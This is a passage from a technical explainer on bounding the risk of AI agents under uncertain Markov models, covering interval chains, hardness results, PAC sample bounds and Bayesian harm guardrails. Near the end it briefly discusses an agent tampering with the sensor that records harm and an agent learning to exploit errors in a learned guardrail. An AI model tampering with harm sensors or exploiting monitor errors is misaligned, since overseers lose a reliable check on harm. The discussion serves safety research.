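*Generalized Parameter Lifting* (Heck, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example with two unknowns, $p$ between 0.3 and 0.6 and $q$ between 0.6 and 0.7. The probability of reaching the target is $p(1-p)q$, which is at most 17.5%. The interval chain gives an upper bound of 29.4%, so it can't confirm that the probability stays below 20%, even though it does for all values of $p$ and $q$ in these ranges.

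The range is too wide in both examples because a higher value of the shared unknown raises the risk at one state and lowers it at another. If a higher value raises the risk at every state, the rectangular range is the same as the true range. For example, if the drone crashed only when the wind came from the left at both gaps, the risk would be $\theta^2$, and both ranges would be 0.16 to 0.36. The ranges also match for the random walk. If the probability of moving right is between 0.49 and 0.51 everywhere, the rectangular range for the risk is 0.12 to 0.88, and each end can be reached with the same probability at every state.

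With independent errors of random sign, the rectangular range for the walk is still correct, but the worst case requires all 99 errors to have the same sign, which has a probability of about one in $10^{30}$. Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025) object to rectangular sets for this reason in *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes*. They compare a rectangular set to a cube whose corners are models with a large error in every direction at once. A ball excludes the corners, and its share of the smallest cube around it shrinks exponentially as the number of states grows.

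In the random walk, comparing the sets by volume can be misleading. Suppose the squares of the 99 errors add up to at most $0.01^2$. The smallest cube around this ball allows an error of 0.01 at every position and a risk as high as 0.88, while the ball allows the risk to shift by only about 0.058. But a ball that contains 99 independent errors of 0.01 needs a radius of about 0.1, and it also contains models in which the errors all point the same way and are largest in the middle, where they do the most harm. The linear formula gives a shift of 0.57 for the worst of these, more than the 0.5 it gives for the cube. Taking the worst case over a set of likely errors therefore loses most of the benefit of independence, even if the set is round. To keep that benefit, the analyst has to use independence to calculate a probability distribution for the risk.

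### How hard it is to find the exact range

For interval Markov chains, algorithms can find the highest risk in polynomial time, which means the running time grows no faster than some power of the chain's size. Chains with shared unknowns, called parametric Markov chains, are much harder to analyze. Heck and colleagues cite a proof that deciding whether some values of the unknowns satisfy a given limit on the risk is as hard as deciding whether a polynomial in several variables has a real root. The complementary problem, checking that all values satisfy the limit, is equally hard.

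The worst case is also hard to find when the set of models has a simple shape. Wiesemann and colleagues proved in 2013 that evaluating a policy over a set of models with flat sides is NP-hard if the set isn't rectangular in any of the usual senses. *Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) restates this theorem. Its own set isn't rectangular because it limits the average of the errors over all states instead of the error at each one.

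Grand-Clément proves a version of this result using the problem of deciding whether a network has a tour, which is a route that visits every node once and returns to the start. No one knows a fast algorithm for this problem. In the proof, each node becomes a state, and a model may allow moves only along the network's links. The probabilities of arriving at each state must also add up to one, just as the probabilities of leaving it do. Because of this condition, the probabilities for different states can't be chosen independently, and the run returns to its starting state after at most $n$ steps on average, where $n$ is the number of nodes. The discounted number of visits to the start is lowest when every return takes exactly $n$ steps, which is possible only if the run follows a tour. A fast method for finding the worst model would therefore also decide whether a tour exists.

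An analyst with a short list of complete models can easily find the worst one by calculating the risk in each. However, *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) proves that finding the best policy for the worst case is NP-hard with only two candidate models and a fixed horizon, whether or not the policy may choose actions at random.

Planning can also be hard when the set of transition probabilities is rectangular. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) shows that finding a nearly optimal policy is NP-hard if the transitions are rectangular but the costs of different states are linked. The costs could be linked if an overseer is unsure which of several lists of unsafe states is correct. The paper also proves that deciding whether some policy satisfies a constraint in every model can be NP-hard with rectangular transitions.

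All of these are statements about the hardest cases. They don't rule out fast methods for particular kinds of shared error.

### Methods that keep some of the dependence

One approach is to split the range of the shared unknown. If the drone's analyst divides the range of $\theta$ into 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.6 and repeats the rectangular calculation on each half, the range for the risk shrinks from 0.16–0.36 to 0.20–0.30. With ten equal pieces, it shrinks to 0.232–0.260. The survey *Parameter Synthesis in Markov Models* (2022) describes parameter lifting, an algorithm that uses this idea. The algorithm first gives each state its own copy of the unknown, which can only widen the range for the risk. It then splits the range of the unknown wherever the result is inconclusive.

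The number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of unknowns. Heck and colleagues reduce the need for splitting by merging transitions that depend on the same unknown. In the drone example, the two gaps become one step with a crash probability of $\theta(1-\theta)$, whose exact range is 0.24 to 0.25. In their own example, confirming the 20% limit takes at least six interval calculations with splitting alone, but only one after merging. Standard parameter lifting could not handle some of their test models, which have up to 100 unknowns, but the new method analyses them within seconds.

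Another approach is to find kinds of dependence for which the rectangular answer is already exact. Grand-Clément discusses sets in which each next-state distribution is a known mixture of a few unknown distributions, called factors. For instance, a delivery robot might sometimes be sent to one of several depots, with unknown probabilities that are the same wherever it was before. The states share the factors, so the set isn't rectangular. But the worst choice for each factor puts as much probability as possible on the riskiest next states, and it is the worst for every state that uses the factor, so the dependence doesn't change the highest risk.

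This result requires rewards or costs that depend only on the current state and action. If they also depend on the next state, evaluating a policy is NP-hard even with a single factor. A risk calculation can meet this requirement by counting the one step a run spends in an unsafe state before ending, instead of the move into that state. The larger limitation is that a factor is a distribution over specific states. An unknown chance of skidding one metre to the left isn't a factor, because the skid leads to a different state from each starting point.

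Kumar and colleagues limit the total size of the errors over all states and actions. They note that the known proof of NP-hardness doesn't apply to the resulting set of models, although this doesn't prove that a fast algorithm exists. They treat the set as a collection of rectangular sets, each of which divides the total error among the states differently. Within each rectangular set, the worst model moves probability from the same good next states to the same bad ones at every state, and only the amount differs, so the search is reduced to one pattern and one list of amounts. In their experiments, the resulting method does much better than a brute-force search.

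The method can't be used with most models of rare failures, because it requires the set to be small enough that no probability in it becomes negative. If the model contains a transition with a probability of 0.00001, the total error can't be much larger than that, and if any transition has a probability of zero, no error is allowed at all.

Another option is to limit how often the environment can deviate from the model. In the "lightning does not strike twice" model, which Grand-Clément also describes, the adversary may use a bad distribution on at most $k$ steps of a run. The usual calculation still works if the state includes a count of the deviations so far, although this makes the set of states larger. If the random walk has an error of 0.01 on at most 100 steps, the highest risk is about 0.52 instead of 0.88. This limit is sensible for occasional gusts of wind, but not for a wrong parameter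 in a learned model, which causes an error at every step.

### One uncertain failure rate for several parts

Shared errors can also change the average risk. Suppose a robot has two sensors of the same type and hits a person only if both fail to detect them. Each sensor misses the person with probability $\lambda$, and for a given $\lambda$ the two sensors fail independently. The risk is then $\lambda^2$. If $\lambda$ is uncertain, the expected risk is

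$$\mathbb E[\lambda^2]=\mathbb E[\lambda]^2+\operatorname{Var}(\lambda).$$

An analyst who squares the average miss rate leaves out the variance. This would be correct if the sensors had different miss rates and the analyst's uncertainties about them were independent, but estimates from the same test data are too high or too low together.

Apostolakis and Kaplan pointed out this mistake in a 1981 paper, *Pitfalls in Risk Calculations*. Nuclear risk analysts call the effect the state-of-knowledge correlation. The parts fail independently, and only the analyst's errors about them are linked, unlike in a common-cause failure, such as a flood that disables two pumps at once.

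The effect can be large for failure rates that are known only roughly. Analysts often describe such a rate with a lognormal distribution and an error factor, the ratio of its 95th percentile to its median. With an error factor of 10, the logarithm of the rate has a standard deviation $\sigma$ of $\ln 10/1.645$, or 1.40, and

$$\frac{\mathbb E[\lambda^2]}{\mathbb E[\lambda]^2}=e^{\sigma^2}\approx 7.1.$$

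If the average miss rate is one in 10,000, the expected probability that both sensors miss is 7.1 in 100 million instead of 1 in 100 million. For three sensors, the expected probability that all of them miss is $e^{3\sigma^2}$, or about 360, times the product of their average miss rates, so each additional sensor of the same type adds less protection than that product suggests.

The first-order formula doesn't show this effect because it is linear in the errors. If the errors are zero on average, so is the predicted change in the risk.

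The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission addresses the problem in Regulatory Guide 1.174, on using risk estimates in decisions about nuclear plants. Analysts can carry the uncertainty in each shared parameter through the whole calculation, for instance by drawing one value per simulation and using it wherever the parameter appears. They can skip this if they show that the correlation is unimportant, for example because few of the main accident sequences contain several events that depend on the same parameter.

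Sharing errors between states hardly changes the expected risk when a single failure is enough to cause harm. In the running example, suppose the chance of failure per step has an average of 0.00001 and an error factor of 10. If each step had an independently drawn chance of failure, only the average would matter, by a lemma of Grand-Clément's, and the risk over 1,000 steps would be 1.0%. If one unknown value applies to all the steps, the expected risk is slightly lower, because a run with a high failure rate can still fail only once. But the true risk may then be far from that average, with a 5% chance that it exceeds 3.7%.

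## Statistical guarantees from a finite number of observations

The intervals in these calculations have to come from data. In the running example, we might have a log of 100,000 steps with one failure, and we need to work out what we can prove about the risk from it.

Statistical guarantees are usually "probably approximately correct" (PAC). *Global PAC Bounds for Learning Discrete Time Markov Chains* (Bazille, Genest and colleagues, 2020) uses the term for an algorithm whose estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the true probability with a chance of at least $1-\delta$. This chance is taken over the data sets that could have been collected. If $\delta$ is 5%, on average at most one analyst in twenty collects a log so unrepresentative that the estimate is off by more than $\varepsilon$, and that analyst has no way of knowing it.

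### What a log without failures proves

If the true chance of failure is $p$ per step, a log of $n$ steps contains no failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. This falls below 5% once $p$ exceeds about $3/n$, so the 95% upper limit on $p$ is about $3/n$ when the log contains no failure. For 100,000 steps without a failure, the limit is 0.00003 per step, or a 3.0% risk over 1,000 steps. With one failure in the log, the limit rises to about $4.7/n$, and the risk over 1,000 steps could be as high as 4.6%.

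To certify a risk of at most 2%, the analyst needs about 150,000 steps without a failure. Even if the true chance of failure per step is 0.00001, as the model estimates, only 22% of logs of that length contain no failures.

The strength of the guarantee depends heavily on the statistical method. Hoeffding's inequality, a common general-purpose tool, assumes the largest possible variance and gives a margin of $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2n)}$. For 100,000 observed steps the margin is 0.0043, which would allow a risk of 98.6% over 1,000 steps. *What Are the Odds?* (2024) instead uses tighter bounds and methods that exploit known features of the environment, reducing the number of samples in its experiments by up to a factor of about 100.

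The $3/n$ rule applies to one event that the analyst named in advance. For 100 such events together, each limit has to hold with 99.95% confidence, which raises the limit for each event to $7.6/n$. The rule also doesn't limit the total probability of all the events missing from the log. Suppose a state has 1,000 equally likely successors and the agent has visited it 1,000 times. Each unseen successor has an upper limit of 0.3%, but together they account for about 37% of the next visits. The Good-Turing estimate of this total, which is the share of observations whose outcome occurred exactly once, is about right in this case.

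### From single transitions to a whole run

*PAC Statistical Model Checking of Mean Payoff in Discrete- and Continuous-Time MDP* (Agarwal, Guha and colleagues, 2022) describes the most direct route to a guarantee for whole runs. The method estimates every transition probability with a confidence interval, calculates the quantity of interest in the estimated model, and uses a theorem about perturbed models to bound the error in the result. The chance that at least one interval is wrong is at most the sum of the chances for the individual intervals. The paper applies this method to long-run reward, but it also works for risk.

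RECREG's guarantee for learned models follows this route. The shield needs a total variation distance of at most $\varepsilon'/H$ at every state and action, and Theorem 2 says how much data ensures this. Goodall and Belardinelli require a number of visits to each state and action of order

$$\left(\frac{H}{\varepsilon'}\right)^2 |S|\,\log\frac{|A||S|}{\delta},$$

where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. With $H=100$ and $\varepsilon'=0.01$, this is $10^8$ times the number of states, before constants and the logarithm.

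To see where the terms come from, recall that total variation distance is the largest error in the probability of any event. Each event is like a coin toss, so Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of an error above $\varepsilon'/H$ to $e^{-2n(\varepsilon'/H)^2}$ after $n$ visits. This is where the square comes from. A set of $|S|$ next states has $2^{|S|}-2$ events that are neither impossible nor certain, and the logarithm of that number is roughly proportional to $|S|$. For ten states, four actions and $\delta=0.05$, the calculation gives about 680 million visits to each state and action, or 27 billion in total. (The constant in the paper's proof is four times larger, because the proof applies an inequality for the full sum of absolute differences to half that sum.)

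Memory states for a rule such as Seaquest's 30-step limit don't increase the number of observations required, because the agent doesn't have to learn how those states change.

The theorem also adds a failure probability of $2\delta$ for every step of a run, so at $\delta=0.05$ the total reaches 1 after ten steps and the guarantee becomes vacuous. If the agent stops updating its model and calculates the risks exactly, a single $\delta$ covers the whole run, because the model is then either accurate enough at every step or not.

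According to Agarwal and colleagues, the direct route requires equal precision for all transitions, even those that hardly affect the result. They add that it uses only the widest interval and that the perturbation theorem ignores the structure of the environment. They consider it unusable beyond a handful of states. The better method is to calculate the highest and lowest risk from the actual intervals. Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019) do this in *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*, and often get reasonably precise results within minutes. They say that earlier methods would have run for longer than the age of the universe on systems with a handful of states.

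### The conditioning of a learned chain

Even if a model estimates every transition probability accurately, its estimate of the risk may be poor. In an example from Bazille and colleagues, a run stays in one state until it moves to one of two end states, each with probability $\tau$ per step. If one end state is unsafe, the risk is 50%. Suppose $\tau$ is 0.00001, but the model assigns 0.000001 to the unsafe state and 0.000019 to the other. Each estimate is off by 0.000009, and the estimated risk is 5%.

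Bazille and colleagues measure this sensitivity by the conditioning of a chain. Consider the states from which a run could still become unsafe but hasn't yet. Let $\ell$ be the smallest number of steps within which a run has some chance of leaving this group from every state in it, and let $\mathrm{Cond}$ be the lowest of those chances. If the absolute errors at each state add up to at most $\eta$, then

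$$|\hat h-h|\le\frac{\ell\,\eta}{\mathrm{Cond}}.$$

In the example, $\ell$ is 1, $\mathrm{Cond}$ is 0.00002 and $\eta$ is 0.000018, so the bound is 0.9, twice the actual error of 0.45.

This is a looser form of the bound $\hat N\varepsilon$ from the section on absolute errors. If a run has probability at least $\mathrm{Cond}$ of leaving the group within $\ell$ steps from every state in the group, it stays there for at most $\ell/\mathrm{Cond}$ steps on average. In the example, the expected absorption time of 50,000 steps gives exactly 0.45. In the random walk between an exit and a cliff, a run can leave from the middle within 50 steps only by moving in the same direction every time, so $\ell/\mathrm{Cond}$ is about $3\times10^{16}$, whereas the expected absorption time is 2,500 steps.

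Conditioning is useful because an analyst can calculate it from the learned chain and use it to decide when to stop collecting data. Bazille and colleagues do this for every property in CTL, a formal language for properties such as whether a run ever reaches a given set of states. Their method requires a list of the possible transitions and adds a small number to each one's count (Laplace smoothing), so that none gets probability zero. It then samples until the number of visits to each state exceeds a threshold proportional to the square of $\ell/\mathrm{Cond}$, for the worst target set. In the running example this ratio is 990, so the threshold is about 1.2 million times the number of samples needed for a single coin.

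They also prove that no finite sample is enough for LTL, a richer language. However small the remaining error in a transition probability, some LTL property has a very different probability in the model than in the real system.

### Whole runs or a model

An analyst can also estimate the risk without a model by running the policy many times and counting the failures. By Hoeffding's inequality, 18,445 independent runs are enough to estimate the risk to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, regardless of the number of states. At 100 steps per run, that is 1.8 million steps, compared with 27 billion for RECREG's condition with ten states. RECREG's condition requires more steps because its guarantee covers every policy and its worst-case bound assumes that all the errors add up.

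For a single policy, most of that gap arises because the bound is loose. Bazille and colleagues prove that if the analyst uses complete runs and estimates each transition probability by dividing counts, the model's risk is exactly the fraction of runs that failed. A shorter proof than theirs uses the fact that every recorded visit to a state is either the start of a run or an arrival from some state. The average numbers of recorded visits per run therefore satisfy the same equations as the expected visits in the learned chain. Multiplying each state's average by the learned chance of failing on the next step, then summing over states, gives the number of failures per run.

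The guarantee for whole runs therefore applies to the model too. Bazille and colleagues use a stopping rule due to Chen, which requires fewer runs when the estimate $\hat h$ is close to 0 or 1:

$$n\ge\frac{2}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}\left[\frac14-\left(\left|\frac12-\hat h\right|-\frac{2\varepsilon}{3}\right)^2\right].$$

With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\delta=0.001$, estimating the probability took about 38,000 runs for a protocol in which it was one half, and 506 for protocols in which it was close to 0 or 1. The printed rule gives 1,007 for the second case; 506 corresponds to $\varepsilon/3$ in place of $2\varepsilon/3$. The largest of these systems had more than a thousand trillion states, and the runs visited almost none of them.

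The next table gives the average number of observed steps in their tests on smaller systems, with $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$.

| System | States | Steps for one failure probability | Steps for all CTL properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 191 | 1,463 |
| 2 | 3 | 991 | 4,159 |
| 3 | 30 | 2,753 | 8,404 |
| 4 | 64 | 1,386 | 1,872,863 |
| 5 | 200 | 18,335 | 79,823 |

System 4 has nine components that fail and get repaired, and the unsafe state is the one in which all nine are broken. The algorithm must visit that state many times to answer questions about what happens after it. But it can estimate the probability of reaching the state to within 0.1 without ever visiting it, because the probability is tiny and an estimate of zero is close enough. A tolerance of 0.1 is far too wide for most safety purposes.

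In 1,000 repetitions on each of the first two systems, the estimated failure probability was within the tolerance 999 and 995 times, compared with the guaranteed 950. The last column is less reliable for states with many successors, because the proof bounds the error of each transition separately and then uses the same bound for the sum of those errors. In System 5, each state has 200 successors and gets about 400 visits, so the errors at a state typically add up to about 0.5 instead of 0.1.

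A model reduces the number of runs needed when the analyst can choose where runs start. Suppose a robot skids in 1% of its runs and 1% of skids end in a collision, so the risk of a collision is one in 10,000 per run. Estimating this risk to within about 14% (one standard error) takes 500,000 ordinary runs, which produce about 50 collisions. With a model, the same accuracy takes 10,000 ordinary runs and 10,000 runs that begin with a skid, provided that a staged skid develops like a natural one. A model can also combine data from different policies and estimate the risk of a policy that has never been run.

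Both approaches become unreliable if the analyst keeps checking an ordinary confidence interval and stops when it looks good. With enough checks, a 95% interval will miss the true value at least once. Kueffner and colleagues instead use confidence sequences, whose coverage guarantee holds at all sample sizes simultaneously, so the analyst can stop at any time.

### Runs without a time limit

The interval method of Ashok and colleagues gives each observed transition its lowest plausible probability. To compute an upper bound on the probability of reaching the unsafe set, it assumes that all the remaining probability leads directly there. The resulting overestimate is limited over a fixed horizon, but it can make the bound useless when there is no time limit. For example, if a machine has switched itself off and will stay off forever, but the data leave even a 0.0001 chance per step unaccounted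 for, the upper bound on its risk is 1.

The analyst needs a reason to believe that the machine stays off. A list of possible transitions is enough. A lower limit $p_{\min}$ on every nonzero transition probability also works, because repeated visits to the off state would then eventually reveal any exit. If an exit exists, the chance of missing it in $n$ visits is at most $(1-p_{\min})^n$. If $p_{\min}$ is 0.00001, about 300,000 visits without an exit rule one out with 95% confidence, which is the $3/n$ rule solved for $n$.

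Using complete runs avoids the problem if we assume that every run in the environment is certain to end, because each run then has a definite outcome.

*Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda et al., 2026) presents an algorithm for an agent that knows neither the transitions nor $p_{\min}$. The algorithm learns a policy that maximises the probability of reaching a goal. At stage $k$, it assumes that $p_{\min}$ is at least $2^{-k}$ and collects enough data for an error and a failure probability of $2^{-k}$ each. The guarantee for each stage is valid once this assumption is true, which happens at stage 17 in the running example. The failure probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail. There are also only finitely many policies that pick one fixed action per state, so there is a gap between the highest probability of reaching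 the goal and the next highest. Once the permitted error is smaller than this gap and no more stages fail, the algorithm returns only optimal policies.

However, the user can't tell whether that stage has arrived, so no particular estimate comes with a PAC guarantee. On nine standard benchmarks, the policies settled at stage 2 in the median case. On one of these, the dining philosophers problem, the upper and lower limits on the probability began to converge only around stage 16. An overseer who needs a number for the risk therefore has to wait for the limits to converge, even if the policy has already settled.

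*Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (2026) makes a related point about proving that a system reaches its target with probability 1. An analyst who knows $p_{\min}$ is guaranteed to see progress towards the target after finitely many samples, but must still estimate the expected values that a certificate also requires.

### Continuous states

In a continuous environment, a run almost never visits exactly the same state twice, so counting transitions doesn't work. A guarantee has to carry information from observed states to their neighbours. Jackson and colleagues do this with Gaussian process regression. Let $f$ be one component of the true dynamics, $\mu(x)$ the fitted value at state $x$, and $s(x)$ the standard deviation that the regression reports there. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

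$$|\mu(x)-f(x)|\le\left(B+\sigma\sqrt{2\,(\alpha+1+\ln(1/\delta))}\right)s(x)\quad\text{for all } x \text{ in the region.}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the largest possible measurement error, and $\alpha$ is the most that a data set of this size could reveal about $f$. The number $B$ limits the norm of $f$, which is larger for functions that vary sharply. (The paper prints an extra factor of about $\sigma$ in front, which can't be right, because the error would then vanish everywhere whenever the measurements were exact.)

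To get a transition probability, Jackson and colleagues shrink the target cell by a margin. When the fitted function maps every point of a cell into the shrunken target, the system can miss the original target only if the regression error exceeds the margin. The inequality bounds the probability of an error that large.

In this formula, much higher confidence requires only a slightly wider error band. With $B=1$, $\sigma=0.1$ and $\alpha=10$, reducing $\delta$ from 5% to one in a million widens the band by 11%. An analyst could choose a tiny $\delta$, treat the band as certain throughout the calculation, and add $\delta$ once at the end. This would avoid treating uncertainty about a fixed function as new randomness at every step.

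The assumption about $B$ is harder to justify. Doubling $B$ to 2 widens the band by 65%, and the data can't rule out a sharp bump between two measurements. Like $p_{\min}$ in a finite model, the limit on $B$ excludes dangers too small to detect from the data.

### Conditions that the data must meet

All these guarantees assume independent samples from an environment that doesn't change. *Automatically 'Verifying' Discrete-Time Complex Systems through Learning, Abstraction and Refinement* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2016) uses logs to check systems, and relies on a learning algorithm that converges to the true model if the recorded runs are independent and come from a Markov chain. It also cites an empirical study in which the results from learned models could differ significantly from the actual ones. If ten robots each record 10,000 steps, each on a different floor, the log holds 100,000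 steps but only ten independent observations of how slippery floors are.

One long run can replace many short ones if the environment keeps returning to all its states. In *Minimax Learning of Ergodic Markov Chains*, Wolfer and Kontorovich (2019) show that the necessary length depends on how quickly the environment's state stops depending on where it started, and on the share of time the environment spends in its least-visited state. An analyst can estimate both from the same run, with confidence intervals.

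The data must also cover every state and action that matters. *Robust PAC Learning of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026) assumes that the possible transitions are known and calculates in advance, for the least favourable model, the probability that an agent reaches each state and action before a run ends. To keep this probability above zero, the implementation assumes that every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.00001.

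RECREG's condition also applies to dangerous actions, so an agent would have to try each of them hundreds of millions of times before the guarantee held, which is feasible only in a simulator. In Goodall and Belardinelli's experiments with small environments, the shield reached the required safety level in almost all cases. It fell short mainly in the larger of these environments, where exploration and estimation are harder.

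## Bayesian bounds and the chance that every candidate model is wrong

The guarantees in the previous section rest on assumptions that no finite log can confirm, such as a lower limit on every transition probability. Instead of committing to one set of assumptions, an analyst can keep several candidate models and let the evidence decide how much weight each deserves. Model $i$ starts with a prior weight $P(i)$. After the analyst has seen data $D$, Bayes' rule gives the model a posterior weight of

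$$P(i\mid D)=\frac{P(i)\,P_i(D)}{\sum_j P(j)\,P_j(D)},$$

where $P_i(D)$ is the probability of the data under model $i$.

The usual Bayesian estimate of the risk is the average of the candidates' risks, weighted in this way. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) look for a more cautious estimate. They assume that one of the candidate models is correct, but nobody knows which. If the correct model has little weight, the average can understate the risk. But the highest risk that any candidate predicts can't be lower than the correct model's prediction. The agent should therefore act on the most cautious model among those still plausible given the data.

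In the running example, suppose five candidate values for the chance of failure per step have equal prior weights, and the log contains one failure in 100,000 steps.

| Chance of failure per step | Posterior weight | Risk over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 54.7% | 1.0% |
| 0.00002 | 40.2% | 2.0% |
| 0.00005 | 5.0% | 4.9% |
| 0.0001 | 0.07% | 9.5% |
| 0.001 | practically 0 | 63.2% |

The weighted average of the risks is 1.6%. If the analyst drops every candidate with a weight below 1%, the highest risk among the remaining candidates is 4.9%. That is a valid upper limit as long as the cut-off hasn't removed the true model.

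### How far the true model's weight can fall

Bengio and colleagues first assume that the observations are independent, that the candidate models are all different, and that the true model is among them with a positive prior weight. The true model's weight then approaches 1 as the data accumulate. They multiply each model's weight by its probability of harm and pick the model with the largest product. Once the true model outweighs all the others, the chosen model's probability of harm is at least as high as the true probability. A model that predicts less harm than the true model then has both a lower weight and a lower probability of harm, so its product can't be the largest.

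The analyst can't tell from the theorem when that point has come. With each observation, the logarithm of the ratio between the true model's weight and another's grows on average by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between them, which is tiny for models that differ only about a rare failure. If the true chance of failure is 0.00002 per step and the rival model puts it at 0.00001, moving from even odds to 20 to 1 in favor of the true model takes about 780,000 steps on average.

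A robot's successive observations aren't independent, and then the true model may never come to dominate. But it is unlikely to lose much weight either. Let $w_t$ be its weight after $t$ observations, $p(z)$ its probability for the next observation $z$, and $m(z)$ the weighted average of all the candidates' probabilities for $z$. Observing $z$ multiplies the true model's weight by $p(z)/m(z)$. Since $z$ really does occur with probability $p(z)$,

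$$\mathbb E\!\left[\frac{1}{w_{t+1}}\right]=\frac{1}{w_t}\sum_{z:\,p(z)>0}p(z)\,\frac{m(z)}{p(z)}\;\le\;\frac{1}{w_t}.$$

So $1/w_t$ never rises on average, which makes it a supermartingale. Bengio and colleagues compare it to a stock whose price isn't expected to rise. An investor who could multiply their money by $1/\delta$ with a probability above $\delta$ would make a profit on average, which is impossible with such a stock. By the same reasoning (Ville's inequality), the true model's weight has a probability of at least $1-\delta$ of never falling below $\delta$ times its prior weight.

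This leads directly to their main harm bound, Proposition 4.5. Let $i^*$ be the true model, and choose a credibility parameter $\alpha$ below $\delta P(i^*)$. A model is credible if its weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at every time and for every action,

$$\text{true probability of harm}\;\le\;\max_{i\ \text{credible}}\ \text{probability of harm under model } i.$$

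(The proof needs only the models whose weight is at least $\alpha$. There are at most $1/\alpha$ of those, and they are all credible by the paper's definition, so an analyst who keeps only them gets the same guarantee and a limit that is at least as tight.)

In the running example, each candidate has a prior weight of 0.2, so the cut-off for 95% confidence must be just below 1%, and the risk is at most 4.9%. The limit from the same log without prior weights was 4.6%.

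The candidate models can disagree completely, and each can describe a whole history with any dependence between its steps, so large and correlated errors don't invalidate the proof. The required cut-off $\alpha$ depends on the true model's prior weight. With a million equally weighted candidates, 95% confidence requires a cut-off of 0.00000005, so a model that predicts danger stays in the set until the evidence against it is overwhelming. If the prior weights are unequal, nobody knows how low $\alpha$ has to be, because nobody knows which model is true.

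Control engineers use a similar idea. *Bayesian Safety Guarantees for Port-Hamiltonian Systems with Learned Energy Functions* (2025) describes controllers that choose only actions that are safe under every model in a credible set. The controllers' safety guarantee is a posterior probability, so it depends on all the prior weights, whereas $\delta$ in Proposition 4.5 is a probability under the true model.

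### An experiment with an exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these rules on a bandit, a problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options (arms) with unknown rewards. There were 10 arms, each with 10 random yes-or-no features that the agent could see. A hidden vector determined which features added to the reward, which also included random noise. The agent had one candidate model for each of the 1,024 possible vectors, all with equal prior weights. If a reward exceeded a threshold, the bandit exploded and the episode ended. The agent preferred arms with high expected rewards, so its goal conflicted with safety. Each episode lasted at most 25 steps, and each setting ran for 10,000 episodes.

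A guardrail blocked every action whose estimated risk was above a permitted level. The researchers compared four ways of estimating the risk.

| Guardrail | Estimate of an action's risk | Result |
|---|---|---|
| True model | The exact risk, which a real overseer wouldn't know | Almost no explosions at low permitted levels, many at 10% |
| Average | The weighted average over all candidates | No explosions at low permitted levels, frequent ones at higher levels |
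| Rule for independent data | The risk under the model with the largest product of weight and risk | Very cautious, although the data weren't independent |
| Credible set | The highest risk under any credible model | Depends strongly on $\alpha$ |

With a low $\alpha$, the credible-set guardrail blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With $\alpha$ close to 1, it rarely blocked anything and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it did about as well as the plain average, though it sometimes had more explosions and less reward.

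The theorem applies only to the very cautious end of this range. Each candidate has a prior weight of 1/1,024, so 95% confidence requires $\alpha$ below about 0.00005. Above about 0.001, the theorem guarantees nothing. The settings that let the agent earn a reasonable reward may work well in practice, but the proof doesn't cover them.

In a separate test without a guardrail, the researchers measured how often the credible-set estimate was at least as high as the true risk. This happened more often than the theorem guarantees, even for large $\alpha$. But for actions with a true harm probability of 0.5, the estimate was usually too low when $\alpha$ was large. The good overall result came from the less dangerous actions, so it is weak evidence of how the guardrail treats the actions it is meant to stop.

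Even the guardrail that knew the true model allowed many explosions at a permitted level of 10%, because that level applied to each action separately. If every action carries a risk of 0.1, the risk over a full episode is

$$1-(1-0.1)^{25}\approx 0.93.$$

To keep the risk of an episode at 10%, the permitted level would have to be about 0.4% per action.

If the guardrail rejected all ten arms, the episode ended harmlessly, but a car on a motorway has no such harmless option. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) therefore compares the predicted harm with the harm expected if the system abstains. The system withholds any output that would raise the log-odds of harm by a set amount or more. Where abstaining is dangerous, the threshold needs a separate analysis, and an agent needs a conservative default action.

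### When the truth is not among the candidates

The Bayesian bounds are not guaranteed to hold if the prior gives the true model zero probability. Bengio and colleagues give an example with a fair coin and two candidate models, one in which the coin is biased towards heads and one in which it is equally biased towards tails. Suppose the models give heads probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. After 10,000 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 100. The odds in favour of one model are then $1.5^{100}$, or about $4\times10^{17}$ to 1, so the analyst is practically certain of a model that is wrong. As the tosses continue, the odds swing back and forth between the two models forever.

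With independent data, posterior weight concentrates on the candidates with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true distribution. This gives limited reassurance about safety, because such a model can still underestimate the probability of a rare failure by a factor of thousands.

An analyst could catch the mistake with the coin by noticing that half the tosses are heads. That kind of check fails when the data don't cover the conditions that matter. Suppose a machine fails far more often in freezing weather, but the log covers only the summer, and all five candidates in the running example assume the same chance of failure all year. The candidates can still fit the log well, but the cautious limit of 4.9% doesn't bound the chance of failure in winter.

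Adding a candidate in which the machine fails in the cold would help, because a summer log contains no evidence against it. The candidate would stay in the credible set and block operation in winter. But the analyst could also add candidates in which the machine fails at high altitude or under any other condition missing from the log, even an arbitrary one, and these could block operation that is safe. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution as an open problem, since some simple theories will treat harmless actions as harmful however large the data set is. They suggest that a mentor could demonstrate safe behaviour to the agent.

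The same logic applies to records of harm. One model may predict when harm occurs, and another may predict when a sensor records it. As long as the sensor works, the data can't distinguish between the models, and with a small enough $\alpha$ both are likely to remain credible. If the first model counts tampering with the sensor as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt at tampering, before any data exist on its effects.

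A set of candidate models broad enough to include the true model of an open environment would be far too large for exact calculations. Bengio and colleagues propose training neural networks to approximate the posterior weights and search for the most cautious plausible model. The theorem doesn't cover these networks' errors, which an agent might learn to exploit.

### The chance that the risk calculation is flawed

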